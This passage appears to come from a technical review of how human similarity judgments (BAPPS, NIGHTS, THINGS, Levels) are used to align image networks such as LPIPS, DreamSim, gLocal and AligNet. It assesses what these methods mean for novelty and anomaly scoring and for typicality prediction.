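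Neither comes near the best possible score, which comes from always choosing the more popular version. According to Severo and colleagues' figures, that would score about 80% on average, though this estimate is also too high because each question had only five answers.

Severo and colleagues suggest that BAPPS may not be a valid benchmark for anything beyond small patches. They also acknowledge that LPIPS and LASI may succeed for different reasons. Either way, LASI's twelve multipliers per pixel contain no information about what dogs or screwdrivers normally look like, yet they predict people's choices about damaged patches almost as well as AlexNet does. A high score on BAPPS is therefore very weak evidence that a metric would place a strange object where people would.

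### DreamSim and differences in pose, layout and shape

A patch of 64 by 64 pixels is too small to show much of an object. For *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) collected judgments about whole pictures that differ in pose, viewpoint, layout, shape or the number of things shown. They gave an image generator the prompt "an image of a" followed by a category name, and made each triplet from three pictures with the same prompt. One picture was the reference, and people made the same kind of forced choice as in BAPPS.

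Fu and colleagues wanted judgments that people make instinctively and agree on. They started with 100,000 image triplets and collected answers over ten rounds, dropping any triplet as soon as two people disagreed about it. The remaining 20,019 triplets, with an average of seven unanimous answers each, form the NIGHTS dataset. If everyone had guessed, fewer than 2% of triplets would have stayed unanimous through seven answers, so most of the 20,019 reflect real agreement.

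DreamSim joins together the vectors of three pretrained networks: DINO, which learned without labels, CLIP, and an open-source version of CLIP. Its distance is one minus the cosine. During training, a triplet adds to the error unless the picture people chose is closer to the reference than the other one by at least 0.05. This is called a hinge loss:

loss = max(0, 0.05 − (distance to the other picture − distance to the chosen picture))

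If the chosen picture is at a distance of 0.30 and the other is at 0.32, the order is right but the gap is only 0.02, so the loss is 0.03. The loss is zero if the other picture is at 0.35 or at 0.90. Training therefore pushes the two pictures into the right order with a gap of at least 0.05, but it doesn't determine how much larger the gap should be.

Only about 20,000 triplets were available to adjust networks with a very large number of parameters. Fu and colleagues used LoRA, a method that adds small trainable adjustments to an otherwise frozen network, and trained about 0.67% of each network's parameters. On triplets they had kept out of training, agreement with people was as follows (guessing gives 50%):

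| Metric | Agreement with people on NIGHTS |
|---|---|
| SSIM | 57.3% |
| LPIPS | 70.7% |
| CLIP | 83.1% |
| DINO | 90.1% |
| The three networks joined, before training | 90.8% |
| The same, with a small trained layer on top | 93.4% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% |

Training removes more than half of DreamSim's disagreement with people. Its 96.2% agreement on NIGHTS isn't comparable with LPIPS's 70% on BAPPS, because NIGHTS leaves out about four-fifths of the original triplets, mostly those people disagreed about. Fu and colleagues also split the triplets at random, so the test pictures can come from categories that appeared in training.

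Filling the foreground of a picture with noise changed more of DreamSim's choices than filling the background, and flipping the reference image left to right changed the fewest. On everyday photographs, a match in overall colour predicted LPIPS's choices better than DreamSim's (65.3% against 58.4%), while a match in the types of object shown, and how much of the picture they filled, predicted DreamSim's better (58.7% against 53.8%). So DreamSim depends more than LPIPS on what is in the foreground. It is also more sensitive to colour than DINO or CLIP.

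Training on NIGHTS raised agreement with the human judgments in BAPPS for nearly all the networks, but lowered agreement with people's odd-one-out choices in THINGS. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that people making quick judgments attend to appearance more than to category. A simpler explanation is that all three pictures in a NIGHTS triplet show the same kind of thing. The training includes no comparisons between different kinds of things, such as birds and bicycles, so it can distort the distances between them while improving the others. Training on NIGHTS can still help with other tasks. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Beginning with You* that starting CLIP's training from the NIGHTS choices improved accuracy on 23 of 29 benchmarks.

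### Charts, and the tastes of particular people

Metrics built on photographs can work surprisingly well on other kinds of image. *Seeing Eye to AI?* (Long, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2025) applied LPIPS-style distances to charts and compared them with two earlier sets of human judgments. Some of the networks matched people's groupings of scatterplots more closely than a version of SSIM tuned on those same plots did, even though none of the networks had been trained on scatterplots.

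For the individual symbols and colours that charts use, the metrics matched people's judgments well on differences in size but poorly on differences in colour and shape. Long and colleagues suggest that the networks capture how marks are spread over an image, which is most of what distinguishes two scatterplots, while people's judgments of colour and shape also draw on other influences, such as cultural associations. This explanation is speculative, but the result shows that a metric can work well on a new kind of image for one property and badly for another, and the difference wouldn't be visible in its average score.

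One response is to adjust a metric to the people and task at hand. In *CLPIPS*, Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to recreate target images by rewriting the prompt for an image generator ten times per target. Each person then ranked the ten results by similarity to the target. The researchers kept LPIPS's network fixed and retrained only the weights that combine its features, using a hinge loss much like DreamSim's. The correlation between the metric's ranking and people's rose from 0.432 to 0.524.

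Trinh and colleagues call the metric personalized, but they fitted one set of weights to all the participants' rankings together. If some of the 20 participants cared mainly about colour and others about shape, the shared weights might suit neither group. They acknowledge this, and add that they haven't directly tested whether the weights work for new images. The result does show that a fairly small number of rankings can shift a general metric towards a particular task.

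### What this says about an unfamiliar object

Suppose a factory's cameras photograph something nobody there has seen before, and the system scores how strange it is by its distance to the nearest normal product. Would LPIPS or DreamSim give a better score than a network not trained on human comparisons?

A metric trained on human comparisons would probably agree with people about what is strange if the object is an ordinary product with a crack or a stain. Its nearest reference is a picture of the same thing without the damage, and people judged very similar pairs for the BAPPS dataset. But a small crack can have almost no effect on a difference averaged over all positions, so an engineer would do better to look at the largest difference at any position as well as the average.

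There is also some evidence that DreamSim works on images unlike its training pictures. Fu and colleagues used it to find the nearest neighbours of sketches, cartoons and other renditions, and people preferred its results 36.8% of the time, against 28.7% for the next-best metric. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs designed to differ from ImageNet's, labelling each picture by its nearest neighbours was right up to 30.9% of the time with DreamSim and 22.5% with the open-source CLIP. When DreamSim's neighbours gave the wrong label, they often looked similar to the picture but belonged to another category. However, the pictures all showed familiar kinds of object, and other examples of each kind were available as neighbours.

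The training helps much less with a wholly unfamiliar object. The choices in NIGHTS show which of two teapots looks more like a third, but they don't show whether an unknown device is closer to a teapot or a drill. The hinge loss also doesn't limit how far apart things end up once they are in the right order. Since training on NIGHTS reduced agreement about broad categories, DreamSim could well be worse than the networks it started from at placing the device among ordinary objects.

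Closer agreement about appearance could even make a novelty score less like human judgments of strangeness. If the references are photographs of red-handled screwdrivers lying flat, a metric that is sensitive to colour and pose may give a blue-handled screwdriver standing upright a higher novelty score than a red one lying flat with a slightly bent shaft. People comparing the photographs might agree that the blue one looks more different, yet they would say that the bent one is the odd screwdriver. An extremely tiny screwdriver might also seem odd to them, but it may not look different at all in a close-up photograph.

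The way researchers collected the pictures also kept strange ones out. Fu and colleagues removed categories such as "man" and "baby" because the generator tended to produce malformed people, which are among the strangest pictures it makes. To learn what people think unfamiliar things resemble, researchers would have to use one as the reference and ask which of two familiar objects it is more like. People might often disagree, and the filter that made NIGHTS so consistent would then remove the question.

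## Experiments that reshape feature spaces, and their effect on anomaly detection

Training on the NIGHTS choices improved agreement about close variants but reduced it for broad categories. Training on the THINGS choices risks the opposite, because random triplets do little to preserve finer distinctions. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2023) compared ways of limiting this damage. They also measured nearest-neighbour anomaly detection before and after training, an unusually direct test of whether human similarity judgments improve novelty scores.

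### Fitting people's choices without losing the neighbours

Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear transformation of each network's vectors to people's choices, as in the 2022 comparison. The transformation maps each vector x to Wx + b, where W is a square matrix and b is a fixed vector.

The larger CLIP networks in the study produce vectors of 768 numbers, so W has about 590,000 entries, while the THINGS choices cover only 1,854 images. Many matrices will fit the choices about equally well, and the penalty determines which one the fit produces.

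The naive transform adds the penalty λ‖W‖², where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W and λ sets the penalty's strength. This pulls entries towards zero unless they help to predict people's choices. The global transform instead uses λ‖W − aI‖², where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and a is the average of W's diagonal entries, so aI only resizes the whole feature space. This penalty keeps the original arrangement except where changing it helps to predict people's choices.

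Suppose a feature space has two numbers per image, the first separating animals from tools and the second recording the size of a screwdriver. Predicting people's choices requires a weight of 3 on the first number, but none of the triplets depends on the second. If the second number gets a weight of w, the naive penalty is proportional to 3² + w², which is smallest when w is 0. A tiny screwdriver then has the same features as an ordinary one. The penalty towards a scaled identity is proportional to (3 − w)²/2, which is smallest when w is 3. Both numbers then grow by the same factor, so the tiny screwdriver stays as distinct as it was.

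The third version, gLocal (short for "global-local"), also tries to preserve neighbours directly. For each ImageNet photograph, Muttenthaler and colleagues turn its cosine similarities to the other photographs into probabilities with a softmax, so that close neighbours get most of the probability. They do this before and after the transformation and add a loss for the mismatch. The whole quantity to minimise is

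(1 − α) × (misfit to people's choices) + α × (change in neighbours) + λ‖W − aI‖².

The neighbour term needs only images, not human answers. Muttenthaler and colleagues chose the α and λ that gave the best agreement with people on held-out objects. Because they didn't tune these values for anomaly detection, any improvement there is more convincing.

They then measured how many of 50,000 ImageNet photographs kept the nearest neighbour they had in CLIP's original space. The share was 12.2% under the naive transform, 73.7% under the global one and 76.3% under gLocal. The ten directions of greatest variation in the gLocal vectors resembled those of the naive transform, while the other 758 stayed closer to the original. So gLocal changes the broad arrangement much as the naive transform does, but preserves most of the detail.

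The cosine distances between some of the THINGS objects show how drastic the naive transform is:

| Pair | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otter and warthog | 0.31 | 0.006 | 0.38 |
| Curry and scrambled egg | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.40 |
| The four pairs that moved furthest apart | 0.26–0.29 | 1.28–1.38 | 0.90–1.06 |

The pairs that moved apart were unrelated things that may look slightly alike, such as handcuffs and a stethoscope. CLIP's original vectors put those two closer together than an otter and a warthog, which most people would disagree with. Both transforms fix this, but the naive one does so by making the otter and the warthog almost identical. If warthogs were the reference set, an otter would then get a novelty score close to zero.

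### Anomaly scores before and after

For the main anomaly tests, Muttenthaler and colleagues treated one class of a labelled image collection as normal and all the others as anomalies. They scored each test image by its average cosine distance to the five nearest normal training images, repeated this with every class as the normal one, and averaged the AUROCs. The table gives results for two versions of CLIP with the same architecture. One was trained on WIT, OpenAI's collection of image-caption pairs, and the other on LAION-2B, a larger public collection. The anomaly figures are averages over ten benchmarks.

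| Network and measure | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIT: odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
| WIT: accuracy after five examples per class | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |
| WIT: anomaly detection (AUROC) | 90.16% | 92.79% | 95.19% |
| LAION-2B: odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS | 47.50% | 60.47% | 60.38% |
| LAION-2B: accuracy after five examples per class | 71.10% | 50.71% | 72.27% |
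| LAION-2B: anomaly detection (AUROC) | 94.79% | 93.09% | 96.65% |

For the WIT version, gLocal cut the share of anomaly–normal pairs that the scores put in the wrong order from about 10% to 5%. The improvement for LAION-2B was smaller, and the naive transform made that network's scores worse. Since the naive and gLocal vectors agree with people almost equally well, agreement on THINGS can't explain the difference between their anomaly scores. The scores also depend on how each transform changes the parts of the feature space that the triplets don't test.

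The naive transform of the WIT version lost nearly nine-tenths of the nearest neighbours and lowered accuracy in learning from five examples by 20 points, yet it still improved anomaly detection. Doing well on these benchmarks probably doesn't require much detail. If the normal class is "airplane" and the anomalies are frogs and trucks, a feature space that merges all airplanes into one point can still score perfectly.

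The explicit neighbour term mattered less than the name gLocal suggests. The global transform, which lacks this term and is only penalised for departing from a scaled identity, reached an average AUROC of 95.49% for the WIT version and 96.33% for LAION-2B. Most of the benefit therefore comes from changing the space only as much as is needed to match people's choices.

The largest gains came on benchmarks where the normal test images belong to different subclasses from the normal training images. In CIFAR-100-shift, for example, each broad class has five subclasses. The system is given three as references, such as bears, leopards and lions, and has to score the other two, tigers and wolves, as normal. On this benchmark, gLocal raised the WIT version's AUROC from 73.69% to 87.11%. That fits the THINGS choices, since people asked to compare a lion, a wolf and a teapot will almost always put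 the two animals together.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also reversed the test, so that one class was the anomaly and all the rest were normal. This is harder because the references are much more varied. With 99 of CIFAR-100's classes as normal, gLocal raised the WIT version's AUROC from 67.08% with the original vectors to 72.24%. The reversed test is arguably closer to what happens when a person who has seen most kinds of things meets a new one.

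### Nobody asked what was strange

All of these tests define anomalies by class label, and no one rated any of the images for strangeness. So even an AUROC of 95% doesn't show whether the scores would rank the airplanes in the same order as people.

Someone who had seen only bears, leopards and lions might find a wolf unremarkable or might think it was the odd one out. The subclass benchmark counts the wolf as normal by definition. The THINGS choices push a network towards the same answer because they emphasise broad categories. The human judgments and the benchmark therefore both favour broad categories, but this isn't evidence that either matches what people find strange.

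gLocal should still reduce false alarms for an engineer whose references cover only some kinds of dog but who wants the system to accept other kinds. It could also help the screwdriver-making system from the earlier example accept a new design of screwdriver while rejecting a spoon. Rejecting an extremely tiny screwdriver would depend on the original vectors having recorded its size, since gLocal mostly preserves the information they already contained.

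### Networks that got worse

The gains depended heavily on the network. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested four versions of CLIP on the ten benchmarks. gLocal raised the AUROC in 35 of the 40 cases, and four of the five exceptions came from a version trained on 400 million LAION pairs. On CIFAR-10, for instance, that version's AUROC fell from 98.80% to 98.39%.

For four networks trained on ImageNet labels, gLocal lowered the AUROC in 35 of 36 cases, often by several points:

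| Network | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, gLocal | Textures, original | Textures, gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 89.43% | 85.63% | 86.33% | 79.51% |
| VGG-16 | 90.33% | 88.00% | 91.15% | 85.50% |
| ResNet-18 | 92.19% | 84.96% | 94.38% | 89.55% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.74% | 89.74% | 94.47% | 91.52% |

Muttenthaler and colleagues conjecture that the transform works only if the vectors contain the concepts by which people organise objects, and that ImageNet training may not produce such vectors. This seems plausible, because a matrix can give more weight to information in the vectors but can't add any. If the network has no direction for "used for sport", the fit has to approximate one from features that correlate with it among 1,854 pictures, and the approximation may fail on other pictures.

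Yet even AlexNet agreed with people slightly more after a similar fit in the 2022 comparison. A model can therefore probably agree more with people and get worse at detecting anomalies, even obvious ones such as a frog among airplanes.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested whether the gains for CLIP depended on people's answers or would have come from any extra fitting. They replaced each person's odd one out with one of the other two objects, picked at random, and fitted gLocal to these wrong answers. For every version of CLIP, the resulting vectors did slightly worse than the original ones at anomaly detection and few-shot learning, and much worse than vectors fitted to the real answers.

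This rules out the penalties and the fitting procedure as the source of the gains. It doesn't show that the information had to come from people's similarity judgments, because wrong answers also contradict ordinary facts about categories. A more demanding control would take the answers from a dictionary, so that given two animals and a tool, the tool is always the odd one out. Mehta and Bonner found that training on a handful of very broad classes produced high agreement with THINGS without any similarity judgments. Dictionary-based answers might therefore do nearly as well on these benchmarks as 4.7 million human choices.

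### AligNet: using one network to teach others

A linear transformation can only rearrange what a network has already learned. Retraining the network could do more, but 1,854 images are very few for that. Muttenthaler and colleagues addressed this with AligNet, published in Nature in 2025. They used the human choices to correct one network, the teacher, and then trained other networks on its answers to millions of new questions.

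The teacher is SigLIP, a network trained on captions. Muttenthaler and colleagues fit a linear transformation with the scaled-identity penalty, much as in the global transform, but to probabilities instead of single choices. A statistical model of the THINGS data estimates what share of people would pick each item in a triplet as the odd one out. If 60% would pick the candelabra, 30% the dog and 10% the cat, the transformed vectors should give those three probabilities, not 100% for the candelabra. The transformation raised the teacher's odd-one-out accuracy from 44.2% to 61.7%.

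They next computed the teacher's vectors for about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs and used them to sort the photographs into clusters. They drew ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's three probabilities for each triplet. Students trained on completely random triplets instead were consistently and substantially less accurate when they later learned from one example per class.

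Finally, they trained other networks, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. This is called distillation. If the teacher's probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃ and the student's are q₁, q₂ and q₃, the loss for a triplet is

p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + p₃ log(p₃/q₃).

If the teacher's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the student's are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the loss is about 0.09. It is zero only when the two sets match. Distillation changes the student's own parameters, so Muttenthaler and colleagues add a penalty for moving them far from their starting values.

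Training the students through a teacher worked better than training them directly on the THINGS choices. When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained two of the students directly, the students were nearly always less accurate than the original networks at learning ImageNet classes from one example. They even agreed less with the THINGS choices than students trained with AligNet did, which suggests that they had overfitted the small set of pictures.

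### Testing broad and fine similarity separately

THINGS can't show whether a network has improved at fine distinctions, so Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new set of judgments called Levels. The final data come from 473 people, who each picked the odd one out in 330 triplets of ImageNet photographs. Five people saw each triplet. In some triplets, all three photographs came from different categories. In others, all three came from the same category, or two came from one category and the third from another.

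The table compares networks with the majority choice before and after AligNet training. Chance is 33.3%.

| Network | Three different categories | All from one category | Two from one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L (class labels) | 35.5% → 68.6% | 40.8% → 59.5% | 93.7% → 94.2% |
| SigLIP (captions) | 46.9% → 68.5% | 53.4% → 60.9% | 82.0% → 93.8% |
| DINOv1 (no labels) | 52.4% → 65.7% | 62.9% → 62.9% | 90.1% → 94.0% |
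| DINOv2 (no labels) | 57.4% → 68.6% | 57.7% → 62.2% | 89.7% → 93.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.3% | 61.3% | 89.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55.0% | 58.8% | 89.2% |
| Agreement between people | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

ViT-L, a large classifier, separated classes almost perfectly but was barely better than guessing when comparing three different categories. Training on class labels had taught it to tell classes apart, but had given it almost no human-like arrangement of them. Another classifier of the same family placed lizards near plants and fruits of similar colour and texture before AligNet, and near other animals afterwards.

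Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the two Gemini models by showing them the three images and asking which was least similar to the others. Their answers were about as human-like as those of the better networks before AligNet, but less human-like than those of the students after it, especially when the images came from different categories. Both Gemini models are out of date, so newer ones may match the students.

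The middle column is the most relevant to novelty scores, because a nearest-neighbour score for screwdrivers depends on comparisons among screwdrivers. The improvement there is surprising, since the human choices behind AligNet mostly concern broad categories. But much of it didn't come from those choices. Muttenthaler and colleagues also trained students on a teacher that they hadn't corrected with any human data:

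| Student and type of triplet | Original | Uncorrected teacher | Corrected teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, three different categories | 35.5% | 57.8% | 68.6% |
| ViT-L, all from one category | 40.8% | 57.5% | 59.5% |
| SigLIP, three different categories | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |
| SigLIP, all from one category | 53.4% | 57.4% | 60.9% |

For ViT-L, copying an uncorrected network produced nearly all the gain within categories, and the human data added two points. DINOv1 started with the best agreement within categories and gained nothing. On the older ratings by Peterson and colleagues, AligNet clearly improved agreement about animals and cars but made no apparent difference for fruits, furniture or vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that this is because THINGS contains more animals and cars. If so, the screwdriver makers would need human judgments about tools to get a reliable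 improvement.

The Levels triplets also come from ImageNet, and nobody selected them for strangeness, so the triplets drawn from one category may include no odd examples of it. A network that agrees with people about which of three ordinary teapots is the odd one out might still disagree with them about how similar a teapot with two spouts is to the others.

### Hesitation and superficial differences

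Levels also includes response times. The median was 2.04 seconds when two of the photographs shared a class, 3.07 seconds when all three came from one category, and 3.25 seconds when they came from three different categories. People tended to be slower on triplets they disagreed about, with correlations between response time and disagreement of 0.33 to 0.44.

Muttenthaler and colleagues compared these response times with the entropy of each network's three probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.57 bits, while three equal ones have 1.58 bits. For triplets of different categories, the correlation between entropy and response time was at most 0.18 before AligNet and roughly 0.4 to 0.5 afterwards. The students had become less certain on the triplets that people found hard. A network that only reproduced the answers people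 chose most often wouldn't necessarily do this, so the change is some evidence that the sizes of the similarities had improved as well as their order.

In a further experiment, the researchers picked the 200 pairs of photographs from the same ImageNet class on which a student of the corrected teacher and a student of the uncorrected teacher disagreed most. They asked 49 people to rate how similar each pair was. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the first student's similarities and −0.12 with the second's. All 49 people gave higher average ratings to the pairs that the first student placed closer together.

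However, the researchers had told people to rate the content of the pictures and ignore superficial visual features. The student model trained from the corrected teacher followed that instruction, placing two pictures of golf carts close together even when they differed in colour or style. Whether this is right for a novelty score depends on how the score is used. An inspector looking for unusual golf carts would want it to ignore whether a photograph is black and white, but someone checking a collection for damaged or doctored pictures would want the score to reflect that.

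### Recognising an odd picture is not the same as noticing it

AligNet improved several kinds of robustness. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each student's vectors and tested it on pictures unlike its training images. When the test images came from different subclasses, such as other breeds of dog, accuracy rose for every network. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that most networks misclassify, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. The average gain was 1.8 points for blurred or noisy images and 1.4 points for drawings, sculptures and other renditions, though SigLIP got slightly worse on both.

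The study calls some of these tests "out-of-distribution", a term that researchers also use for anomaly detection, but the tests measure whether a classifier recognises a strange picture of a dog as a dog. A novelty detector should give that picture a higher score than ordinary pictures of dogs. These goals can conflict, because a feature space that moves a sketch of a dog closer to photographs of dogs makes the sketch easier to classify but lowers its novelty score.

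A large part of AligNet's benefit for learning from few examples also came from copying a stronger network, rather than from human judgments. With one example per class, AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of network and data set, but students of the uncorrected teacher improved almost as much. The corrected teacher did better than the uncorrected one in 80 of 110 combinations, by a small but statistically significant amount.

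In another test, Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a network from scratch on the AligNet triplets alone. It nearly matched the other students on THINGS, but when it learned ImageNet classes from one example each, it classified only about 27% of images correctly, compared with 56% for a pretrained network of the same size. A network can thus agree with people about broad similarities while being fairly poor at telling specific kinds of object apart.

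Muttenthaler and colleagues list some limitations of AligNet. It doesn't account for the effect of context on similarity, or for more complex relations between things. Individuals and cultures may differ systematically, and a single teacher averages over those differences. Human judgment also has flaws and contradictions, so perfect agreement with it may not always be desirable. This last point applies to novelty scores too, since a factory might prefer a detector that reacts to hairline cracks people overlook.

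### Which judgments help with which tasks

Both of these methods used THINGS. To find out whether other kinds of judgment help more widely, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations?*, trained several networks on NIGHTS, whose triplets show variants of the same kind of scene or object. They used the same hinge loss as DreamSim, then compared each network with its original version on other tasks:

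| Task | Effect of training on NIGHTS |
|---|---|
| Counting objects | Better in 35 of 36 comparisons |
| Estimating depth | Better in 27 of 36 |
| Dividing an image into labelled regions | Better in 16 of 20 |
| Finding the same item of clothing in a shop's photographs | Better for every network |
| Classifying everyday photographs | Mostly worse |

The counting result is particularly relevant to anomaly detection because Sundaram and colleagues estimated the number of objects in a picture from its nearest neighbours. Training on NIGHTS had moved pictures with similar numbers of objects closer together, probably because the pictures within a triplet often differed in number. A nearest-neighbour novelty score should therefore also be more sensitive to number, which would help detect a packet of screws with one missing.

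Classification, however, got worse. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that pictures which look alike to people may belong to different categories, so moving them closer together makes the categories harder to separate. This would presumably also lower the network's score on a standard anomaly benchmark, which is based on class labels. The network could do worse on that benchmark while getting better at noticing an unusual number of screws.

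When they repeated the training with the same number of THINGS triplets, counting and clothing search got worse. Triplets of damaged patches from BAPPS, or triplets based on ImageNet classes, made little difference. The THINGS result fits the failure of the naive transform, since this training, unlike gLocal's, had no term for preserving neighbours. In the original training, performance on the clothing task peaked early and declined after about 1,000 steps, although it stayed above that of the unmodified network.

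Researchers are still varying how and when to use such judgments. Hu and colleagues use them before the main training on captions instead of after it. They also describe another method, which trains CLIP to reproduce the 66 numbers per object that summarise the THINGS choices, and which brought CLIP closer to human judgments and brain responses. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) reports that aligned networks also help researchers work out from brain activity what someone is looking at. Alignment may not help people understand a network's features as directly. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) asked people to predict where a feature would respond in a new image. People found this consistently harder for self-supervised and other general-purpose networks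 than for networks trained on labels. Yet plain classifiers, which are trained on labels, were among the networks furthest from people's broad similarities before AligNet.

### From similar actions to human values

The experiments on images measure how alignment affects recognising or counting things. Wynn and colleagues tested whether alignment helps a machine learn which actions people approve of, which is closer to the concern behind conservative concepts. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and had people rate how moral each one was from 0 to 100. They also collected people's similarity judgments for pairs of actions, and similarities from a range of language models.

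Each simulated agent used one language model's similarities and couldn't change them. In every round it chose one of ten available actions, received a noisy version of that action's human rating, and updated its estimates. After 1,000 rounds with 25 of the actions, it had to choose among the other 25 without further feedback. Actions rated below 50 counted as harmful.

The agent estimates the value of a new action from similar actions it knows. In the simplest case, where it knows two actions that are completely unlike each other, the estimate is

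(similarity to the first × value of the first) + (similarity to the second × value of the second).

Suppose stealing candy has a value of −30 and returning a lost wallet has a value of +40, measured from the neutral point of 50. If stealing a bicycle has a similarity of 0.8 to stealing candy and 0.1 to returning the wallet, its estimated value is −24 + 4 = −20, and the agent avoids it. If those similarities are instead 0.1 and 0.6, the estimate is −3 + 24 = +21, and the agent may well steal the bicycle to learn its actual value.

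Agents with more human-like similarities did better in the learning phase and also on the 25 new actions. In simulations with artificially corrupted similarities, an agent with a sufficiently misaligned feature space did worse than one that ignored similarity altogether.

Wynn and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten kinds of human judgment, including honesty and fairness, and alignment helped with nearly all of them. The exception was judging how difficult new actions are, where better alignment brought no statistically significant benefit, perhaps because difficulty depends on who is doing the action. In a control experiment, the agents had to learn the number of characters in each description. As expected, human similarities weren't the best ones for that, so alignment isn't an advantage for every task.

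The comparison between language models can't fully separate alignment from general quality, because a model that represents language better may also have more human-like similarities. The simulations avoid this problem, but only by using invented values. The raters were all English-speaking internet users in the United States, and the actions they rated came from a single category of an existing ethics data set. Wynn and colleagues call alignment helpful but not sufficient.

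The agents also had ratings of the known actions, which a novelty score does not use. Stealing a bicycle is very similar to stealing candy, so if the reference set includes both theft and honesty, stealing a bicycle gets a low novelty score however wrong people think it is. An unusual act of kindness could get a much higher score.

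## Direct tests against human ratings of typicality, strangeness and originality

gLocal improved anomaly detection on benchmarks that define anomalies by class label. A more direct test is to ask people how typical or odd each item is and compare their ratings with a score from the network. Researchers have done this fairly often for typicality but less often for strangeness. Most of these tests used networks that had not been adjusted to match human similarity judgments.

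### Typical bananas and typical teapots

In *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*, Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015) had 30 people rate photographs from eight everyday categories, including bananas, pillows and teapots. The researchers picked 16 photographs for each category, varying them as much as possible. People looked at all 16, then rated how well each one fitted their idea of the category.

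Lake and colleagues scored an image's typicality by how strongly a network responded to the correct category. The rank correlation between these scores and people's ratings, averaged over the eight categories, was 0.67 for two networks and 0.63 for a third. The average ratings from two random halves of the group of raters correlated at 0.92. An older method that used hand-designed image features reached 0.28, although it had also learned from more than a thousand examples of each category.

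Lake and colleagues also tested a measure closer to a novelty score than the strength of a category response, which isn't a distance. They averaged a network's vectors for 1,300 training photographs of a category and calculated the cosine similarity between each new photograph's vector and that average. At the top layer, this similarity predicted people's ratings as well as the category response did, with a correlation of 0.67, while earlier layers predicted them less well.

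The three networks' correlations with human ratings varied a lot by category. They were between 0.73 and 0.82 for bananas, but between 0.07 and 0.38 for teapots. Even for bananas there was a systematic difference. People preferred yellow bananas without spots, while one network rated a spotted banana and a greenish plantain about as highly as those. Lake and colleagues suggest that people may compare each banana with an ideal one. Most real bananas aren't perfect, so averaging photographs of them won't produce that ideal.

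People thought rectangular bed pillows more typical than decorative couch pillows, but the network ranked them in the opposite order, perhaps because its training photographs included few bed pillows. If so, better distances wouldn't correct the ranking, because the reference set would still contain mostly couch pillows.

### Does the same network predict both similarity and typicality?

Günther, Marelli and Petilli (2023), in *The challenge of representation learning*, compared 26 networks with human judgments of similarity and typicality. In one data set, 480 people judged the visual similarity of 3,000 pairs of photographs. In another, 902 people saw sets of five photographs with the same label, such as "lemon", and picked the most and least typical. The sets covered 1,500 labels and gave 7,500 typicality ratings.

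For similarity, they computed the cosine between the two photographs' vectors. For typicality, they computed the cosine between a photograph's vector and the average of 100 to 200 others with the same label. They did this at each layer of each network. These are the rank correlations with people's judgments for four of the layers:

| Layer | Similarity of pairs | Typicality |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, best layer for similarity | 0.774 | 0.361 |
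| VGG-M-1024, best layer for all ratings together | 0.741 | 0.389 |
| DarkNet-53, best layer for typicality | 0.648 | 0.400 |
| VGG-F, best layer in an earlier study | 0.721 | 0.316 |

Of the more than one thousand layers across the networks, the one that agreed most with people about similarity ranked 35th for typicality, and the one that agreed most about typicality ranked 114th for similarity. A layer that agrees with people about similarity therefore has a good chance of being one of the better layers for typicality. But among the best layers, more agreement on one didn't come with more agreement on the other, and no layer scored above 0.400 for typicality.

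The typicality correlations are probably too low because Günther and colleagues computed them over all 7,500 photographs, while people only compared photographs that had the same label. A rating therefore measures how typical a lemon is beside four other lemons, but the cosines also differ between labels. If five lemons have cosines of 0.90 to 0.94 with the average lemon, and five sofas have cosines of 0.50 to 0.70 with the average sofa, the least typical lemon scores higher than the most typical sofa. Such differences lower the correlation even if the cosines rank the photographs within each set exactly as people do.

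Inbar and Golan (2025), in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, avoided this problem by predicting people's choices within each set of five. They kept 785 labels for which all five photographs clearly showed the named thing, and used vectors from five vision transformers, including CLIP and DINOv2. They combined each network with three theories of how people represent categories:

- In the prototype theory, an image is typical if it is close to the category's average.
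- In the exemplar theory, it is typical if many known members of the category are close to it, which is roughly the reverse of a nearest-neighbour novelty score.
- In the decision-bound theory, it is typical if it is far on the category's side of a boundary with other categories, as in an ordinary classifier.

Each combination gives every image a typicality score s. The predicted probability that someone picks image i as the most typical and image j as the least is proportional to e^(sᵢ − sⱼ). With three images scored 2, 1 and 0, there are six possible answers, and the model predicts that 54% of people will pick the first as most typical and the third as least.

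A set of five allows 20 answers, so guessing is right 5% of the time. The best of the 15 combinations was right 15.3% of the time, a little over a third of the way from guessing to the noise ceiling of 32.75%. It combined the prototype theory with a network trained on ImageNet labels, but its lead over the others wasn't consistently significant. So the data don't show whether distance to a category's average or to its individual members predicts typicality better.

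Inbar and Golan also tried giving each feature its own weight, as Peterson and colleagues did for similarity. The weights improved the fit to people's typicality choices, but the improvement disappeared on new data. Inbar and Golan suggest this may be because each label has only one set of five photographs. Weights fitted to millions of similarity judgments might carry over better, but testing that would require a different experiment.

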